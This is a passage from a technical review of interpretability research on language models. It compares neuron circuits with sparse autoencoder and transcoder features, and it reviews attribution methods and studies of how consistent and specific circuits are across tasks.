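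RelP is still a reasonable choice for factual questions. It takes about as much computation as AtP and avoids some of AtP's worst errors on large parts of the model. It also finds smaller faithful neuron circuits than IG on the one task where researchers have compared them carefully. Researchers don't know whether it finds better neurons than AtP for a question like the one about Dallas. They could find out by scoring the neurons for the fifty capital questions with all three methods and comparing how faithful the resulting circuits are at the same sizes.

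## Are single neurons the right unit, or are learned features better?

A list of neurons explains an answer only if the neurons mean something individually. Many researchers have doubted this because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. They train separate networks to find units that are easier to interpret, called features, and build circuits from those. Arora and colleagues argue that this step is often unnecessary.

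### Superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent Texas, sugar and plural nouns. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
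|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Sugar | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Plural nouns | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect Texas, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the corresponding components of the Texas direction and adds the results. This gives 1 if only Texas is present and −0.5 if only one of the other concepts is. An activation function can turn the −0.5 into zero. If Texas and sugar occur together, both are detected at half strength, so this works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. However, neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and has no single meaning.

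One response is to train models that have less superposition. Gao and colleagues trained models with almost all weights set to zero, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. But they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, and training them is extremely inefficient. Most researchers instead try to separate the overlapping features in existing models.

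### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works in two steps and draws its few active features from a much larger set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form of the first step, which computes the features f from the activations x. The second step rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(W(x − d) + b), and reconstruction = Pf + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and P and the constants b and d to keep the reconstruction close to x, with a penalty on the total activation of the features. The penalty leaves most features at zero on any given token. In the example above, an SAE with three features could learn one for each concept.

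The reconstruction is never exact. The penalty is partly responsible, because weaker activations reduce it even when the same features stay active (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that published SAEs reproduced 70% of the variance in a middle layer's MLP outputs for Gemma 2 2B and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit researchers usually put the rest into an "error node", which lets the model run normally but has no interpretation.

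SAE features are also hard to trace through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature tends to be a dense combination of many neurons, so working out how a feature before the block affects one after it might involve thousands of neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this because it learns to reproduce the block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point. Anthropic's circuit for the Dallas question used the cross-layer transcoder from *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

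### Why two studies seem to disagree

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features because they considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same SAEs to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and their results seem to show that features are the better unit. About 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Ablating a few features badly damaged performance, but it took hundreds of ablated neurons to do the same damage.

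Arora and colleagues found no such gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where neuron circuits for the same kind of task were about as small and faithful as SAE circuits. RelP alone can't explain the difference, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it too.

A more likely explanation is that the two papers use "neuron" differently. Marks and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of a model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues' procedure, so their 1,500 neurons were probably coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues' neurons were the hidden activations inside the MLP block, before the down-projection.

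They also tested the importance of this choice within Llama, keeping the model and the task the same:

| Model | Unit | Attribution | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features | RelP or IG | About 100 for most of the behaviour |
| Pythia-70M | Neurons, in the broad sense | RelP or IG | About 1,500 for half of the behaviour |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coordinates of MLP outputs | IG | About 100 times larger than with hidden activations |
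| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden activations | IG | Somewhat larger than with SAE features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden activations | RelP | About 200 for nearly all of the behaviour, similar to SAE features |

Switching from outputs to hidden activations made by far the largest difference. Replacing IG with RelP then closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

The Llama rows are a controlled comparison, but Llama and Pythia differ in several ways besides the definition of a neuron. Llama has over 100 times as many parameters, its MLP blocks have gates, which Pythia's lack, and the SAEs were different. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates may let a block hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. So neurons may still be a worse unit in Pythia-70M, even with the better definition. Testing Pythia-70M's hidden activations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition.

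Error nodes also make the SAE circuits look smaller than they are. An error node counts as one unit, but it can contain everything the SAE failed to reproduce at one place in the model. In Pythia, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted performance, so the 100 features didn't account for all of the circuit's performance. Arora and colleagues also allowed error nodes in their SAE circuits, which makes it more impressive that neurons did equally well.

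When the comparison was repeated in two Gemma 2 models, hidden activations again gave smaller circuits than MLP outputs, about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model and much smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model. Using an SAE with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 in the smaller model made little difference. The paper is more cautious about SAEs here, describing neurons as approaching their performance or remaining competitive. The advantage of hidden activations over MLP outputs therefore holds in all three models, but the evidence that neurons fully match SAEs comes mostly from Llama.

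### Why hidden activations give smaller circuits

Arora and colleagues' explanation is that hidden activations form a privileged basis and MLP outputs don't. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would produce the same logits. This is because normalisation depends on the stream's length, which a rotation preserves, and we can fold any learned scaling into the matrices. But each coordinate of an MLP output would be a mixture of the old ones. Since the model works equally well either way, it gains little from giving a single coordinate a meaning.

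The same trick fails inside the MLP block. Suppose the gate matrix gives 2 and −4 for two neurons. SiLU turns these into about 1.76 and −0.07. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get −1.41 and −4.24, which SiLU turns into about −0.28 and −0.06. No rotation can recover the original result, because rotation preserves a vector's length and the new pair is much shorter. The individual coordinates therefore affect what the block computes, and training can use them.

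The contribution of a neuron that matters for an answer is also spread thinly across the block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron writes to the residual stream along a direction with 4,096 entries. A circuit of hidden activations can include the neuron as one node, but a circuit of output coordinates could need thousands of nodes to capture its contribution, and each of them would include contributions from other neurons too.

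The attribution scores fit this explanation. With IG, the scores of hidden activations were more spread out than those of other units and had more extreme values, so fewer of them were needed to add up to a large effect. They were also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. This doesn't prove that the nonlinearity is the cause. A more direct test would be to rotate the hidden activations at random and check whether circuits made from the rotated coordinates are much larger.

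### Which units are easier to interpret?

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions need to improve. For example, neuron L19/N12056 had the highest score at the subject noun in one agreement task. The automatic description of its negative activations is "direct references to objects or concepts". When the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly, they found a fairly clear meaning that the description had missed. The neuron responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they".

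Ye and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features on a standard set of tests. The table gives results for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, including a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token. The last column is for an untrained model with random weights.

| Measure | SAE features | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
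| Share of variance kept | 0.594 | 1 | 0.238 | 1 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

SAE features are somewhat easier to describe than neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons removes most of that advantage but discards about three quarters of the variance. SAEs are better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues warn that the score for this is very unstable. Neurons are less prone to splitting, where a simple concept such as "starts with S" is divided among several features.

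The random model detects known concepts nearly as well as the trained model, so that test provides little evidence about which unit is better. Small differences in scores are weak grounds for preferring one.

Human inspection showed even fewer differences. One of the researchers examined 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which kind each one was, and recognised a pattern in 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoders' advantage came from surface patterns such as particular words or punctuation. Similar numbers of each kind had a broader meaning (8 neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features). With one annotator and 50 units per group, these results are only suggestive, but they don't support the view that learned features are generally clear and neurons are not.

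Working with neurons also requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, so researchers can analyse any open-weight model immediately and repeat the analysis at different points in its training. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the chosen features rather than the model's own mechanism.

### Many transcoder features are neurons

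In October 2026, transcoder researchers Shabalin and Piotrowski responded to the case for neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They compared neurons with 13 published transcoders and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call these features "neuron features".

To make the comparison, they first divided each gated neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the gate result g is large, SiLU barely changes it, so the activation is about g × u, where u is the result from the other matrix. The gradient with respect to the block's input is then

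u × (gate weights) + g × (up weights)

The neuron responds most to the sum of the two sets of weights when g and u are both 3, and to their difference when g is 3 and u is −3. These two directions are nearly at right angles, which helps explain why a neuron can have one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron.

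Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up only 8.9% of one transcoder's features but 63.8% of all feature activations. In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16.2% and 59.2%. This also helps explain why Ye and colleagues found that only 3.2% of a transcoder's features matched a neuron. They counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active. They also used a stricter threshold and looked at a middle layer.

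The features that don't match neurons seem less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the other, and roughly half of these matched neurons. The researchers also compared each transcoder's gradients with those of the MLP block it imitates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron-matching features scored about the same on their own, while the other features scored only about 0.05. This is a serious weakness for circuit tracing, which relies on such gradients, but it doesn't show how the features would perform in an ablation test.

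Neuron features can also have large effects. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In this case, at least, a researcher would find much the same mechanism using either neurons or transcoder features.

Their comparison of whole models is less conclusive. When they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, the model's predictions got much worse. After they trained a linear correction for each layer, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. But they trained the correction partly on that same measure, which favours neurons, and transcoders still reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. Relevance propagation avoids the harm from removing neurons because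 it calculates scores with every neuron active.

Polysemantic neurons are still a problem, especially when they are only moderately active. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model texts that activate each of two units and asked it which unit a new text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly worse with neurons when the texts covered the full range of activations. This matters for circuits because a neuron can have a high relevance score without being unusually active.

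Transcoders are also much better at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers picked the best single unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated this unit most contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for the transcoder and never for neurons. For the Qwen3 4B transcoder, the figure was only 21.7%, so the advantage depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder. Neuron features are less common in early layers. Learned features may therefore be more useful in the early layers, where the model has to recognise a name in the question such as "Los Angeles", than in the later layers that produce the answer.

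Transcoders can sometimes make later layers easier to interpret too. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, but are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

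## Do the same neurons recur from one question to the next?

Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Tracing the same question about Chicago would produce another list, and the method doesn't guarantee that the two would overlap much. Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if most of the same neurons appear from one example of a task to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than other tasks. Neurons that every prompt needs would be consistent but not specific, while those that matter for only one question would be highly specific but never recur.

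### How much of a circuit recurs?

Li and Subramani measured both properties on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), CopyColors (multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt), and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC science questions. They used five models of two to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they traced 1,000 examples and kept another 200 for ablation tests. They scored neurons, attention heads and whole MLP blocks, once with RelP and once with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients.

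Each example's circuit was its top 10% of neurons, and the task circuit contained the neurons found in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over all examples. If an example's circuit has 1,000 neurons and 45 of them are in the task circuit, its share is 4.5%.

| Measure | Neurons, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG |
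|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 4.5% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| Necessity | 50% | 49% | 11% | 56% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 26.8 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

Over 95% of the neurons in a typical circuit are therefore specific to the example rather than to the task. Differences in question length can't explain this, because each neuron's score is the sum of its relevance over all token positions.

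Reuse also depends on how varied the questions are. In Llama 3.2 3B, each example's circuit has about 22,900 neurons. The RelP task circuit has about 6,600 neurons for CopyColors but only 485 for the ARC challenge set, so reuse on those science questions can't be higher than 2.1%. Both tasks are multiple choice, but the CopyColors questions are all of the same kind, while the science questions cover many subjects.

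Weak, noisy neurons near the cut-off don't seem to explain why so few neurons recur. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, about 2,290 neurons per example, only 79 recurred in at least half of the challenge circuits, which is at most 3.4% of any one circuit. Li and Subramani didn't test circuits as small as the Dallas one.

The small number of MLP blocks explains much of the high reuse of heads and blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit of 10% of its components contains about 24 components. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks, so any two circuits had to share most of their components. In Gemma 2, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical.

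### Do the recurring neurons matter for their own task?

Few neurons recur, but removing them lowers the model's accuracy a lot. Li and Subramani set the task circuit to zero and, for comparison, an equal number of random units. Necessity in the table is the extra accuracy lost with the task circuit, as a share of the model's original accuracy. Random neurons are a weak control for this comparison. Li and Subramani write that neuron circuits have higher necessity than circuits of heads and blocks, but on average this holds only for RelP. With EAP-IG, the neuron circuits score slightly lower.

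The specificity gap is better evidence. It is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The gap is 26.8 points for neurons found with RelP, compared with 5.4 for heads and blocks. The neurons' gap rises to 30.7 when ablation sets activations to their average instead of zero, but falls to 14.8 when each example's circuit includes the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

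Circuit size could distort this comparison, because ablating a larger circuit should do more damage to any task. But for the science questions, the difference in size makes the result stronger. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the ARC challenge set has 173 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,570. Ablating a task's own circuit still removed 55% to 72% of the accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC sets, while ablating other tasks' circuits removed 26% to 31%.

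The model normally gets 57% of the challenge questions right, so a loss of this size leaves it no better than random guessing among four options. It may have lost scientific knowledge stored in the 173 neurons, or it may no longer be able to match an answer to its letter. The second explanation seems more likely, because the researchers made each second prompt by reordering the options.

Neuron circuits for different tasks rarely overlap. The main exception is the two ARC sets, which ask different questions in the same format.

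Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered the areas of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. On average, two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of their neurons, while two tasks from different areas shared 3.0%. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other areas.

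So the specificity of neurons doesn't seem to be limited to small models or to RelP. But Han and colleagues compared broad abilities, and neither study tested whether the neurons for one fact are specific to that fact.

### Two methods find different circuits

The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. The index is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 28% of their neurons. For heads and blocks the index is 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

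Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. In Qwen3 4B, the task circuit for the ARC challenge set has 276 neurons with EAP-IG and 1,902 with RelP. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only about 0.15. The 50% rule also adds to the disagreement, because a neuron that appears in 51% of one method's circuits and 49% of the other's counts as a mismatch.

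Even so, it is more accurate to describe each result as the neurons that a given method selects at a given cut-off than as "the" circuit for a task. The two methods' neuron circuits are about equally necessary and equally specific, so these tests give no reason to prefer one. Both may be parts of a larger mechanism that fails when enough of it is missing.

The methods may agree much more about the strongest neurons. Yao and colleagues compared RelP with a form of integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The results aren't directly comparable, because that task is simpler and the researchers averaged the scores over many sentences, but this overlap suggests that the choice of method affects a short list less than a list of thousands.

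### Learned features do not solve the problem

Low reuse could be partly due to polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings and so might appear in a circuit for a different reason each time. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with SAE features from the residual stream. Average reuse with EAP-IG was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the science questions and Boolean logic, feature reuse was between 2% and 5%.

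The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits but roughly a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Using SAEs with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on the three tasks tested. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and the circuits left the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place. Still, they suggest that giving each unit a clearer meaning wouldn't make the circuits for different science questions much more alike.

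Results from the indirect-object task suggest why. When the researchers ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next. The second ablation removed over a thousand features, so some damage was to be expected. But the first result shows that features can recur without being necessary for the answer.

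### A grammar circuit that carries over

Yao and colleagues found a much more general circuit for subject-verb agreement, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond to plural nouns, and the head carries this information to the position before the verb. Of the eight neurons there, three promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. The researchers found most of the candidates with RelP, added a few using another method, and then removed three that made little difference.

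They found the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other sentences. They measured necessity as the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappeared when they replaced the circuit's activations with average ones. To measure sufficiency, they copied in the circuit's activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. A sufficiency score of 100% means copying the activations changed the verb preference as much as changing the subject itself.

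| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with another subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No extra phrase | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

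The circuit also worked with new nouns (82% sufficiency) and new verbs (85%). It failed most clearly when the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency then fell to 42%, perhaps because the neurons that select the verb form work mainly when the preceding word is a noun.

This success is compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found, because reuse measures the share of the selected neurons that recur, not how much the behaviour depends on them. The top 10% in Pythia-1b would be about 13,100 neurons. If only these 18 recurred in every sentence, reuse would be 0.14%, even though they carry most of the agreement signal.

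Subject-verb agreement is also unusually well suited to a general circuit, because every sentence requires the model to determine whether the subject is singular or plural. Questions about state capitals share the request for a capital, but each involves a different state and a different answer.

The circuit shrank to this size gradually. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but it then needed about 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures, compared with about 31 at the end. The main attention head also changed. Similar behaviour can therefore depend on different parts of the same model at different stages of training.

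### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that the model works differently in the two cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using either common or rare words. They extracted 75 circuits by removing connections one by one when removal barely affected the output. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated extractions for words of similar frequency. Even circuits that shared as few as 21% of their connections worked equally well on each other's data.

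The connections that seemed special to one frequency range improved performance on the others by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check their tests, they ran them on small transformers that did use two different rules for one task, and the tests detected the difference.

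In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that one task has one mechanism. They made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven.

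They also found a single circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, whereas the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Most of the combined circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A faithful circuit can therefore be two mechanisms joined, and a circuit averaged over fifty questions about capitals could combine fifty separate lookups.

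Chughtai and colleagues found that several mechanisms contribute to the same answer. Rai and colleagues cite this finding when they list factual recall among the tasks with several mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a model uses different mechanisms for different facts.

Both studies traced connections between heads and MLP blocks, so their figures may not apply to neurons. But both also tested each circuit on the other's data, and doing the same with neurons would be better than counting how many are shared. If ablating the neurons found for one wording of the Dallas question has the same effect on another wording, the neuron lists for the two wordings may describe one mechanism even if they overlap very little.

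### Selecting neurons by language

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used LRP to look for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in Llama 2 7B. For each language, they calculated every neuron's relevance on many inputs and then the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

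Selecting neurons for high kurtosis favours those that score highly on only a few inputs, which a consensus rule discards. A neuron that scores 20 on half of the inputs and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If it scores 20 on only one input in fifty, its kurtosis is about 48.

The researchers set each group of neurons to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in all three languages. The first row of the table gives its original accuracy, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

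| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English group | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 |
| Chinese group | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Vietnamese group | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 |
| Random, same number as Chinese group | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Random, same number as Vietnamese group | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The best result came from the Vietnamese group. Removing its neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to chance, while removing random neurons had little effect. But removing the Vietnamese group also lowered English accuracy almost as much as removing the English group did, so its neurons are not used only for Vietnamese.

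The Chinese group failed the test, because removing it harmed Chinese less than removing random neurons or either of the other groups did. It scored 0.078, compared with 0.153 for random neurons, which contradicts Le and Li's statement that their method consistently scores higher on language specificity than random selection. The Chinese group did better when GPT-4o graded the model's free-form answers, though the original answers averaged only 2.4 out of 10.

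Removing the same Vietnamese group from the chat version of the model lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. This effect is much more specific, and it shows that some neurons found in one version of a model still matter after further training. However, the Vietnamese test measured reading comprehension while the other two measured academic knowledge, which may partly explain the differences between languages.

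### Is low reuse a flaw for facts?

Low reuse could be the correct result for factual questions, since a neuron for Texas shouldn't recur when the question is about Chicago. Suppose each question about a state capital depends on 250 neurons, of which 50 help with any capital and 200 are specific to the city and state. Reuse would then be 20%, and a method that reported 90% would have missed most of what distinguishes one fact from another. L23/N8079 is an example of a general neuron, as it affected the choice between capital and state on most of the fifty questions.

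Low reuse still makes it hard to find a single circuit for "recalling capitals". The neurons that recur probably represent the wording, the answer format or the request for a capital, and the consensus rule would then remove the neurons that represent the facts themselves. The results on indirect objects and on the two ARC sets both suggest this.

But noise would also produce low reuse. If small changes in wording changed which neurons the method found for the same fact, the method would be unreliable, and a reuse score calculated across questions about different facts wouldn't show it. A test would be to trace several wordings of the Dallas question and compare their circuits with those for Houston and Chicago. If the method is reliable, the Dallas circuits should share most of their important neurons. The Houston circuit should contain the same neurons for Texas and "Austin" but different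 ones for the city, and the Chicago circuit should share little beyond the general neurons for naming a capital. If the circuits for two wordings of the Dallas question differed as much as the Dallas and Chicago circuits, the low reuse would be a flaw.
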